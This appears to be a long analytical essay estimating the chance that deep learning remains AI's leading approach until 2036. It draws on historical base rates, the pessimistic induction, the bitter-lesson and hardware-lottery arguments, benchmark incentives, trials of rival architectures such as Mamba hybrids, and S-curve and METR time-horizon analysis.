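The computer scientist Nello Cristianini (2014) used Thomas Kuhn's ideas to look for changes of paradigm in the contents of the field's longest-running conference series. He was interested in the success stories that researchers hold up as examples of good work, because newcomers learn from them which questions and answers count. When a community replaces its examples, its goals and methods also change. The most recent change he identified was the move to data-driven methods centred on machine learning.

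This diagnosis described a change that had already happened, and it still holds, since learning from data remains the leading approach. Cristianini later argued in *The Shortcut* that recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, represent AI better than theorem-proving programs do. By 2026 the obvious example was the chatbot. If examples define a paradigm, the field has arguably entered another one since 2014 without giving up learning from data, so his test doesn't produce a single list of changes either.

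### From the list to a base rate

Hao's list has five changes in the 68 years from 1958 to 2026. Suppose that such changes arrive at random, at a constant but unknown rate of λ per year. The probability of S changes in t years is then proportional to λ^S e^(−λt). A forecaster who began by thinking every rate equally likely should now weight each rate by that expression. The chance of no change over the next s years is e^(−λs) for a given rate, and its weighted average is

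(t/(t + s))^(S + 1)

which is the formula for recurring events used earlier for changes in the training recipe. Here it gives (68/78)^6, or 44%. A forecaster might instead begin by thinking every order of magnitude equally likely, so that a rate between 0.1% and 1% a year is as probable as one between 1% and 10%. The exponent is then S, and the answer is (68/78)^5, or 50%. Someone who simply takes the observed rate of 5/68, about 7% a year, as the truth gets 48%.

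So even on Hao's list, deep learning has about an even chance of leading until 2036. Domingos's forecast is very different because he assumed that changes come on schedule, while this calculation assumes they come at random. Deep learning has already outlasted that schedule, since it has led for 14 years and every earlier approach on the list led for about 10 to 12.

A list with one entry per decade can hardly avoid finding about one change per decade. Other ways of dividing the same 68 years give different answers:

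| Division of the history | Changes | Chance of no change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hao's list | 5 | 44% to 50% |
| The 1970s and 1980s joined as one symbolic era | 4 | 50% to 58% |
| The 1990s and 2000s also joined, as one era of competing statistical methods | 3 | 58% to 66% |
| Three waves: symbolic AI, statistical learning, deep learning | 2 | 66% to 76% |
| Hand-written rules, then learning from data | 1 | 76% to 87% |

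Each of these can be defended. Knowledge-based systems were symbolic, which justifies treating the 1970s and 1980s as one period, and Hao's account of competition justifies doing the same for the 1990s and 2000s. The three-wave version assumes that symbolic AI led from the start. AI100's history fits that better than Hao's, since the leading figures in its account of the 1960s are Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote general problem-solving programs rather than neural networks. The last row is a forecast for learning from data, which could outlast deep learning. Counting the transformer as a sixth change, instead of merging periods, gives 38% to 44%, but that is a forecast for transformers.

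Historians disagree about when the field was doing well. Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that some date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and expectations, from about 1973. But the computer scientist Nils Nilsson called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Changes of mood are different from changes of method, and using one to date the other can easily move a boundary by several years.

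The history of AI gives deep learning a 44% to 76% chance of lasting another decade, depending on how one divides that history into separate approaches. This range counts against near-certainty either way. But it is about as wide as the range from deep learning's age alone, and the history includes at most five changes of approach, which are too few to narrow it.

### Wentworth's waves

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth recalled thinking in 2014 or 2015 that deep learning looked like earlier cycles of excitement. He had expected the algorithms to be unreliable and the enthusiasm to fade into another winter. About ten years after the start, he thought, somebody would show that the method was equivalent to some Bayesian model, and it would then become an ordinary tool until a new paradigm restarted the cycle.

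He still thought this had been about right until 2017. Transformers then arrived only about five years into the wave, instead of the usual 10 to 15, without an AI winter in between. By 2022 another five years had passed. Extrapolating from the two most recent cases, he wrote that the next shift was already slightly late.

This mattered for his timelines because he guessed that deep learning was about one transformer-sized shift away from human-level AGI. He put a 20 to 30% probability on timelines of about five years. He also expected the next shift to be harder than the last, and said that if another year or two passed without one, he would expect a much longer wait. His median forecast was for that slower scenario.

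No new architecture has displaced the transformer since. The newsletter TheSequence describes frontier systems as still containing a transformer, often in a "mixture-of-experts" version that sends each token through only part of the network. It attributes the main improvements to better data, stronger reinforcement learning, tool use and longer reasoning. The five-year pattern therefore failed for architectures, which is unsurprising because it was based on only two cases. Wentworth's caution that the wait might be longer proved more accurate.

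It is hard to say whether the larger forecast failed, because it didn't define a shift clearly enough. Wentworth excluded diffusion models, which generate images, because they didn't open up whole new classes of application. Reasoning training might qualify as a shift by that test, in which case one came in 2024, seven years after the transformer. If it doesn't, there has been no shift for more than nine years, and his rule implies that human-level AI is further off than he thought in 2022. Yet the 2026 panel, in Smith's summary, found AI already transforming mathematics and software development.

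### The opposite mistake

Domingos and the 2021 panel expected the leading method to change more than it did, while other forecasters have underestimated how much AI's capabilities would change. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes several who assumed that future AI would use better versions of the methods of their day.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 study of jobs and automation is his first example. He quotes them as writing that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for each contingency. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written the rules. (The quotation is a little unfair, since the same study argued that large data sets were already extending automation to less routine work.)

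After deep learning's first successes, economists began to describe AI systems as "prediction machines", the title of a 2018 book by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. The description fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019, which mostly learned to predict labels from labelled examples, but it gave little hint of generative AI. Erdil also reproduces a table that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016, showing what AI could do at the time. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which seemed central by 2025.

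Erdil's most recent example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The sum starts with the roughly 20% of US tasks, measured by wages, that language models could affect. Of these, 23% would be worth automating, a share borrowed from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. Automation saves 30% of the labour cost on them, and labour is about half of their total cost, so the total saving is 15%. Then 4.6% × 15% is 0.7%. (Erdil converts the 15% saving into a productivity gain of 17.6% and gets 0.8%.)

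He accepts this as a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better". He objects that the sum leaves out the many tasks that no system can do today but that systems of the 2030s probably will.

The objection is sound, but while events have contradicted the descriptions of AI in Erdil's older examples, Acemoglu's number could still prove right. His forecast runs until about 2034, and Constantin reports that the 2026 AI100 panel still found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data. Slow adoption could also keep output growth low, however capable the systems become.

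The leading systems stayed deep neural networks throughout, so none of this is evidence that deep learning will be replaced. But a change in how those systems were trained was enough to make a careful description of AI obsolete within a few years.

Erdil thinks that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks, he prefers to start from the human brain, which shows that suitable algorithms exist. He estimates that finding them would take between 10^30 operations, which is at least as many as people have used on AI so far, and 10^45, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every order of magnitude in this range as equally likely. If the total computation used on AI grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. He halves this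 because he has doubts about the model, but adds that AI developers have advantages over evolution that should raise it again. The estimate doesn't depend on any method's track record, though it assumes ignorance in much the same way as the Lindy estimate.

### "Every earlier approach fell"

The simplest argument from history is that every past approach to AI lost its lead, so deep learning will too. Philosophers call this form of reasoning the pessimistic induction, and its best-known source is a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan. He listed theories that were successful in their time but that scientists later abandoned, such as the caloric theory of heat and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Because successful theories have so often turned out to be false, proponents infer that today's probably will too.

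The fact that every past approach to AI lost its lead is almost no evidence that deep learning will, because an approach counts as past only if it has lost its lead. If expert systems had kept theirs, they would be the present approach, and every past approach would still be one that had lost its lead. The number of past approaches and how long each lasted are useful evidence, but the base rate already includes them. Even if deep learning were certain to lose its lead eventually, the date would remain unknown, and it could still be likely to lead in 2036.

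A better version of the argument is that each approach was supposed to lead to human-level AI and none did. This is a reason to doubt that current methods are sufficient for human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that some early researchers did expect human-level machines within a couple of decades, but that people often exaggerate how widespread the hope was. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected such machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful expert systems. So the record contains one clear case of an approach that failed after its leaders promised human-level AI, and a few others where the leaders promised less.

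Expert systems show that an approach can work, make money and still lose its lead. By 1986 one of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring customers' orders, and the chemical company DuPont had about 100 in use and 500 more in development. Neural networks show that an approach can also regain the lead after falling out of favor. Their funding collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple versions in a 1969 book, but on Hao's list they are both the first approach to fall and the one that leads now.

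### Counting research instead of years

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach gave an influential reply to the pessimistic induction in 2011. The amount of scientific work has grown exponentially, doubling every 15 to 20 years, and he estimated that at least 80% of it has been done since 1950. Nearly all of Laudan's abandoned theories come from the earlier period, and the best theories have been stable since. A sample that weights each period by the amount of work done in it therefore supports optimism about current theories.

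The same reply looks even stronger for AI. The survey *The Pulse of AI Research* counted 105,983 papers in four AI-related arXiv categories between January 2025 and March 2026, more than six times as many as Hao's team found in one category over 25 years. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but AI research has plainly grown very fast. If it has doubled every three years throughout, 96% of all AI research has taken place since 2012, and deep learning has led the field that whole time.

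But exponential growth also means that most of the research lies ahead. Measure deep learning's age in research done instead of years, and assume that each unit of research tests the method equally. If effort doubles every d years, the survival formula becomes

chance of lasting s more years = (2^(t/d) − 1)/(2^((t + s)/d) − 1)

With t = 14, s = 10 and d = 3, the chance is 24.4/255, or about 10%, compared with 58% when counting calendar years. It is lower because the next ten years would contain more than nine times as much research as the past 14, so the method would have to survive far more testing. If research effort doubles every five years instead, the chance is 22%, and if it doubles every ten, 38%. If effort doubled every three years until 2026 and then stopped growing, the chance is 29%.

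Fahrbach's reply has the same weakness. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 15 to 20 years, scientists will do as much work in the next doubling period as in all of history so far, and the stability seen over the most recent 80% of past work may not continue.

The weak point in the 10% is the assumption that all research tests the method equally. History counts against it. If every approach had faced the same risk per unit of research, the five changes on Hao's list should be spread evenly over all the research ever done. The chance that all five would fall within the first 4% of it is about one in ten million. Even with only two changes, it is about one in 600. So either a unit of recent research threatens the leading method much less than a unit of early research did, or deep learning is much harder to displace than its predecessors were. (Early research may have grown more slowly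 than this assumes, which would make the mismatch smaller, though not small.)

There are good reasons to think recent research is less of a threat to deep learning. Most of it improves deep learning, for instance by cleaning training data or making a transformer run faster. Such a paper tests the method only weakly, in that the improvement might not work. Returns may also diminish, because ten teams looking for a successor in the same places aren't ten times as likely to find one as a single team. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of testing, the research since 2012 amounts to 4.7 doublings and the next ten years add 3.3. The chance that deep learning lasts those ten years is then 4.7/8, which is 58% again.

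The right estimate depends on how much research is aimed at replacing current methods, and few researchers do that work. If the amount has stayed constant since 2012 and continues at the same level, the calendar estimate of 58% applies. If it has grown as fast as the whole field and each unit of research counts equally, the 10% estimate applies. Total paper counts can't distinguish the two cases because they include both work on faster transformers and attempts to replace them.

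## Why the field has stayed with deep learning

Deep learning's 14 years in the lead are evidence for another ten only if whatever kept it there still applies in 2036. The usual explanation is that developers keep choosing deep learning on merit, because no other method improves as much with more computation. The main alternative is lock-in, meaning that chips, software, training, benchmarks and money favour whichever method is already dominant. Merit would explain why so few researchers look for a replacement, since they would have little to gain. Lock-in would also discourage them from looking, and the lack of research into alternatives would then help keep deep learning in the lead.

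### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that deep learning has lasted on its merits is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a reinforcement learning researcher. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as though they will always have the same amount of computation, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works for a while, but then the gains level off and a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes it. Sutton thinks the two kinds of method that can keep benefiting from more computation are search, which examines many possibilities, and learning.

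He gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that used search and learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical models. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

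All four examples support the claim that exploiting computation beats building in knowledge, but they give much less support to deep learning itself. The chess program hardly learned. The statistical speech models relied on computation more than built-in knowledge, yet another method replaced them because it made better use of even more computation. The bitter lesson is therefore a reason to expect search and learning from data to last, but it is compatible with deep learning being replaced.

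The winners also contained more human knowledge than the essay suggests. IBM's chess machine judged positions by thousands of features that its builders had chosen with help from grandmasters. Vision networks relied on convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same small pattern can appear anywhere in an image. Later results in vision, though, favoured Sutton's view. In 2020 Google researchers applied a transformer without convolution to images. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, but slightly better after training on 300 million.

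A bigger problem is that Sutton picked fields in which extra computation improved results. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe a field in which it didn't. The symbolic programs of early AI solved toy problems, but the number of possibilities exploded as the problems grew. If a game allows 30 moves at each turn, looking one turn further ahead takes 30 times the computation. Those programs used search, as Sutton recommends, but gained little from it. A method has to improve enough with each doubling of computation to justify the doubling, and Sutton's examples don't show how long deep learning will keep doing so.

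The history of AlexNet, the network behind the breakthrough of 2012, fits the lesson best. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. AlexNet had eight layers instead of three and 60 million parameters instead of 10,000, and its error rate was more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor. A design that had been out of favour for years won once it had enough data and computation. But it also needed the right kind of chip, and the case for lock-in starts from that dependence.

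### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware and software held neural networks back for about three decades before they succeeded.

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each requires a million multiplications, which can all be done at once. CPUs, the standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s, were better suited to running varied instructions one after another. Data had to pass between processor and memory through a single channel, and a deep network quickly used up the channel's capacity. Researchers therefore had backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes for gradient descent, long before they could use it on networks with many layers. AI's main programming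 languages, Lisp and Prolog, also helped symbolic AI because they handled logical expressions well.

Graphics chips, or GPUs, ended the wait by accident. Manufacturers designed them to draw video games, which takes many simple calculations at once. Training neural networks does too, and in the 2000s researchers began to use GPUs for it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

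Once a method succeeds because it suits existing hardware, new chips are more likely to be designed for it. Hooker puts the cost of developing a chip at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and a chip pays off only if customers have the same use for it for more than three years. Designers therefore optimise for matrix multiplication, which companies already run, and unusual ideas fall further behind. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips.

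The mechanism is plausible but hard to test because, as Hooker admits, nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may simply have been a bad idea. Luck may also have mattered less than the word "lottery" suggests, affecting when deep learning succeeded more than whether it did. By the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer make single processors much faster, so they put more of them on each chip. Any method that needs many simple calculations at once would have benefited sooner or later.

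The dates also limit how much of the delay could have come from habit. Hooker cites attempts to run neural networks on GPUs from 2004, Koch and Peterson date the first convincing demonstration to 2007, and AlexNet followed in 2012. Once suitable chips existed, the field took five to eight years to switch to neural networks. For part of that time it lacked a dataset like ImageNet, which provided the 1.3 million labelled images AlexNet needed.

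### Has AI research become narrower?

If lock-in is strong, research should have narrowed as deep learning took over. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in 1.84 million arXiv papers posted up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers and used a statistical model to sort the words of the abstracts into 750 topics, then dropped 193 that were uninformative. For each year, they calculated three measures of diversity in three versions each. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, adds up the following product over all pairs of topics:

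pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same papers. The index counts each pair in both orders, so a field with two topics at a distance of 1 has an index of 0.5 if each topic has half the research, and 0.18 if one has 90%.

On this index, and on a simpler measure of how evenly research is spread, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The remaining measure, which ignores how common each topic is, levelled off earlier. The pattern mostly held when the team changed how it selected papers and topics, though some versions of the analysis showed a recent decline.

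AI research became more varied while deep learning was taking over. This is only weak evidence against strong lock-in, because the index measures the variety of topics, not methods. Papers on medical scans, translation and self-driving cars count as different topics even if they all use the same network. Klinger and colleagues also found that symbolic techniques and statistical methods outside deep learning lost ground, which is closer to the narrowing that lock-in predicts.

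The researchers expected companies to do narrower research than universities, since companies have more reason to pursue whatever pays soonest. In random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. The difference is less certain for individual organisations. The researchers compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each had published. In the simpler form of this analysis, only two of the nine versions clearly show less diversity at companies. The narrowest organisations included Stanford and MIT as well as Google and Microsoft.

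Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches. The number of papers on neural networks began to rise sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly constant. The field was growing exponentially and the newcomers were working elsewhere, so the other approaches' share of papers shrank rapidly.

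### How benchmarks favour the leader

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the field's history and concluded that it has stayed with deep learning partly because it measures progress with benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public ranking of models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spread benchmarking after the disappointments of the 1980s. Until then, it had given leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions and had no reliable way to judge the results.

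A benchmark reduces success to one number, usually accuracy. A researcher who needs a publication can slightly improve the best existing method, or start on something new that will probably score worse for years. Koch and Peterson argue that the first choice is much safer. Deep learning made that choice even safer, because larger networks and datasets reliably raised the score. Deep learning also moved power to companies with the necessary data and computers. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the improvement from adding data and computation might shrink, but "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, which isn't true of searching for a new idea.

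Their evidence on motives comes from interviews, and the paper counts would look much the same if deep learning were simply better. But the incentive seems to have persisted after chatbots arrived. *Position* (2026) still criticizes machine learning for rewarding small gains on leaderboards over new ideas.

Benchmarks helped deep learning become dominant. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalled that neural networks had carried a lot of stigma. It took striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark that everybody understood, to change people's minds, and he thought that without it the change might have come many years later or not at all.

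Both accounts can be right. A public ranking favors the leading method while its rivals score poorly, but it also shows as soon as one of them becomes competitive. If a new approach needs ten years of tuning before it scores well, a benchmark doesn't help it during those years. Neural networks survived such a period because a small group, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, kept working on them while other methods were ahead.

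### Large fields and their most-cited papers

Lock-in could also arise without benchmarks or special chips, because a field publishes too many papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. For each subject, they compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking in the next. The predicted correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the order stayed the same, was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000.

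New papers in large fields were also less likely to displace older ones. Chu and Evans call a paper disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the papers it built on. By this measure, about 49% of papers were disruptive in a field of 1,000 papers a year and 13% in a field of 100,000. They suggest that overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which pushes authors to present their work that way. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, so few spread through the whole field.

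This fits AI, which is among the largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. But highly cited papers may stay at the top because they are good. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans raise this possibility themselves, suggesting that a small field may explore until it finds fruitful ideas, which then make it grow. They found that field size had an effect beyond that of time, but couldn't rule out other causes. Citations are also a poor guide to which methods researchers use, since a paper about a successor to the transformer would still cite the transformer.

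The study's result on speed is more relevant to a forecast. In a small field, a paper that eventually joined the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, new papers were less likely to get there, but those that did typically took less than a year. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), which discusses the study, named deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as exceptions to the slowdown, because small laboratories could check for themselves that these tools worked. The same would presumably apply to a successor to deep learning if small laboratories could afford to test it.

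### Trials of rival architectures

Attempts to fix an expensive weakness in transformers are the closest thing to an experiment on why the field keeps its methods. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. A cheaper replacement could save laboratories a great deal of money. Researchers had proposed dozens of replacements by the middle of 2023, but none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches.

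Linear attention is one of these proposals, and some algebra shows where the saving comes from. Leave out the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. The output for a token with query q is then the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens, where kᵢ is a token's key and vᵢ its value. Because q is the same in every term, it can come out of the sum. With the queries, keys and values written as rows of numbers, and ᵀ turning a row into a column:

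Σ (qkᵢᵀ)vᵢ = q(Σ kᵢᵀvᵢ)

The bracket on the right is a grid of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The network updates this grid after each token and doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, belongs to a related family called state-space models. Mamba also keeps a summary of fixed size, and the content of each token determines how much of the old summary to keep.

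Gu and Dao reported that a small Mamba model, with about three billion parameters, matched transformers twice its size. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared larger models of both kinds, each with eight billion parameters and trained on the same data. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tests but did worse on tasks that required copying from a text or learning from examples in the prompt, such as looking up a number in a long phone book. Mamba stores what it has read in a summary of fixed size, which has to leave something out, and that may be the number someone later asks for.

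The team then built a hybrid with attention in only four of its 56 layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted it would generate text up to eight times as fast.

If developers choose methods on merit, they should have adopted hybrids after such a result, and some did. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open model from September 2025, uses linear attention in three of every four layers, and Qwen3.5 kept that arrangement in early 2026. IBM and Nvidia released open models that combine attention with Mamba layers. Two other leading developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, kept attention throughout V3.2 and GLM-5 but reduced the computation it requires by having each token attend to only a selection of earlier ones.

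The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its January 2025 model, but returned to full attention that October with M2. Its engineers explained that their hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but proved weaker at multi-step reasoning when they trained larger ones. They also found the software for linear attention immature. Only the immature software is the kind of disadvantage that Hooker describes, since the weaker reasoning is a shortcoming of the method itself.

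On the whole, this record favours merit at the level of architectures. Rivals got well-funded trials, and several developers adopted the parts that worked. Attention has survived even in the hybrids because it does something that the cheaper layers can't. (Hybrids also make it harder to settle a bet on whether transformers will stay on top.)

But only designs that run well on GPUs got this far. In 2024 Dao and Gu reworked Mamba so that it relied more on matrix multiplication, which GPUs do fastest. Dao had earlier helped to make ordinary attention much faster by reorganising how GPUs move its data, which raised the standard for any rival, including Mamba. Because all the contenders were deep neural networks trained by gradient descent, their trials are evidence about the transformer's future but give almost no evidence about deep learning's.

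### Gradual change or a sudden fall

If merit alone keeps a method in place, even a slightly better one should spread quickly. Lock-in adds a cost of switching. Suppose a laboratory spends B a year on computation, a new method would save a fraction g of that, and switching costs C once. A laboratory that plans H years ahead should switch if

g × B × H > C

If B is $10 billion a year, C is $6 billion and H is three years (all invented figures), the new method has to save more than 20%. No laboratory would switch for a saving of 15%. If further work raises the saving to 25%, every laboratory in a similar position has a reason to switch at about the same time. The old method would then have stayed in use after a better one existed, and its use would have barely declined before dropping suddenly.

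Larger budgets weaken this kind of lock-in. If B rises to $40 billion and the cost of switching stays the same, a saving of just over 5% is enough to justify the switch. Hooker's highest estimate for a new chip, $80 million, is only 0.4% of what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI in 2022. A cost that size can prevent a university from switching, but it is too small to stop these companies. Uncertainty about g probably matters more to them, since MiniMax found that good results in small trials may not hold in larger ones.

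Reasoning training shows how quickly the field can adopt a new method when switching is easy. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a competitor and much of its recipe four months later. By the middle of 2025, all the leading laboratories had a reasoning model. This is evidence against strong lock-in to training recipes. But reasoning training used the same chips and the same pretrained transformers, so developers gave up almost nothing to adopt it. A method that needed different chips, or couldn't start from existing models, would be much harder to adopt.

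A plateau would also have different effects under the two explanations. François Chollet, the researcher who created the programming library Keras, told Koch and Peterson that he expected new directions once the current approach had "run out of steam". On the merit account, deep learning's dominance depends on its continued progress, so he should be right. Under strong lock-in, deep learning could remain dominant through a long plateau, because a rival would still need new chips and years of tuning.

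Lock-in also makes deep learning's survival since 2012 weaker evidence of its quality. Transformers and training recipes have faced serious competition in those 14 years, but deep learning itself has faced very little at comparable scale. Its market share would also give little warning of a sudden fall. Small trials of other methods on unusual chips would give better warning, even though most of them will fail.

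## What growth curves can show about a coming plateau

A replacement for current methods might come without warning, but a plateau should give some warning, since progress would presumably slow before it stopped. People who expect a plateau often point to the S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens towards a maximum. Nothing grows exponentially forever, but the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about when the flattening will start.

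### Why early data can't locate the top

The standard S-curve is the logistic. If y is the current level, K the maximum and r the initial growth rate, then

growth rate = r(1 − y/K)

An exponential curve keeps growing at the rate r. A logistic curve that has reached 1% of its maximum still grows at 99% of that rate, so at this stage the two look the same. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves that start out alongside it.

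| Year | Exponential | Logistic, maximum 910 | Logistic, maximum 9,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 256 | 200 | 249 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 482 | 920 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 819 | 4,311 |

In year 6, the exponential and the two logistic curves are within 7% of one another. By year 13, the exponential is ten times as high as the lower logistic. One logistic's maximum is ten times the other's, but to tell them apart in year 6, an analyst would have to measure the current level to within about 6%.

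Nobody measures AI that precisely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that correcting one modelling mistake lowered its scores for recent systems by up to 20%. The data become much more informative near the inflection point, where a logistic curve reaches half its maximum and its yearly gains start to shrink. The lower curve reaches this point just before year 10.

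### What other technologies did

Astral Codex Ten gives the airspeed record as an example of a real plateau. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. It has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft could have accurately predicted their top speed and still badly underestimated how fast people would later fly. Demand contributed as much as engineering to the final plateau. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had already flown at about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but nobody wanted to pay for ordinary aircraft that fast.

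The same post lists forecasters who saw a plateau too early. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* kept showing new solar installations levelling off, and they kept growing. The United Nations did the same with falling birth rates, repeatedly projecting that they were about to stabilise. (The energy agency describes its projections as scenarios based on existing policies, not forecasts. That excuses some of the error, though not the fact that it was nearly always in the same direction.)

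The management scholar Clayton Christensen studied disk-drive makers in 1992 and found that the components of their drives followed S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels for different firms. IBM switched early to a new kind of read-write head, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept improving the old kind well past the point where others had given up on it. Switching early brought no clear advantage. Christensen suggested that a forecast that a technology is maturing can slow its progress, because firms stop investing in what they think is nearly finished. The same could happen in AI. If laboratories move money from pretraining to reasoning training because they expect pretraining to stall, a later slowdown in pretraining won't show that they were right.

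Not every technology follows a single S-curve. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tracked 14 technologies in four markets, including lighting and computer monitors, and reported in 2005 that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump sharply. So even a real flat stretch doesn't prove that a technology has reached its limit.

### Limits that come from a mechanism

A forecaster can also work out a limit from how the technology operates. In computer chips, for example, two trends looked equally reliable for decades, but only one broke in the mid-2000s.

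In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors didn't make chips overheat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it has to move), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Halving every dimension halves C and allows engineers to halve V and double f. Power per transistor falls to 1/2 × 1/4 × 2, or a quarter. Four times as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

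This works only as long as the voltage can keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and each tenth of a volt taken off the voltage at which it switches on raises the leakage at least tenfold. Dennard's paper noted that this part of a transistor's behaviour doesn't scale. By about 2005 the leakage had become too great to lower the voltage much further. With the voltage fixed, halving the dimensions and doubling the speed gives four times the heat per square centimetre. Clock speeds had risen exponentially until then, but they stopped at a few gigahertz. The end was foreseeable from the physics of leakage, but a curve fitted to clock speeds in 2003 would have shown little sign of it.

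Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued after Dennard scaling ended, despite decades of forecasts that it would end too. Some of those forecasts were based on physics. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that silicon chips might eventually hold 10 million to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about ten billion per square centimetre. The calculation assumed materials and a transistor shape that engineers later changed.

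A limit derived from a mechanism is therefore only as good as its assumptions, but people can check them. Someone who estimates a limit by fitting a curve to AI progress has no such assumptions to check. Resource limits on AI are derived from mechanisms, so they need arguments about power, chips and data instead of a fitted curve.

### Two measures of AI progress

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to plot general AI progress on one chart. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

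The current method uses 228 tasks, most of them software engineering. METR pays engineers to attempt each one, typically about four times, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it lacks usable attempts and relies on an expert's estimate. AI systems then try the same tasks, and a program scores the results. For each system, METR fits

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 6 and β is 1, for example, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the system succeeds on 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute ones. The release date plays no part in this calculation. The exponential trend appears only when METR plots the horizons against time.

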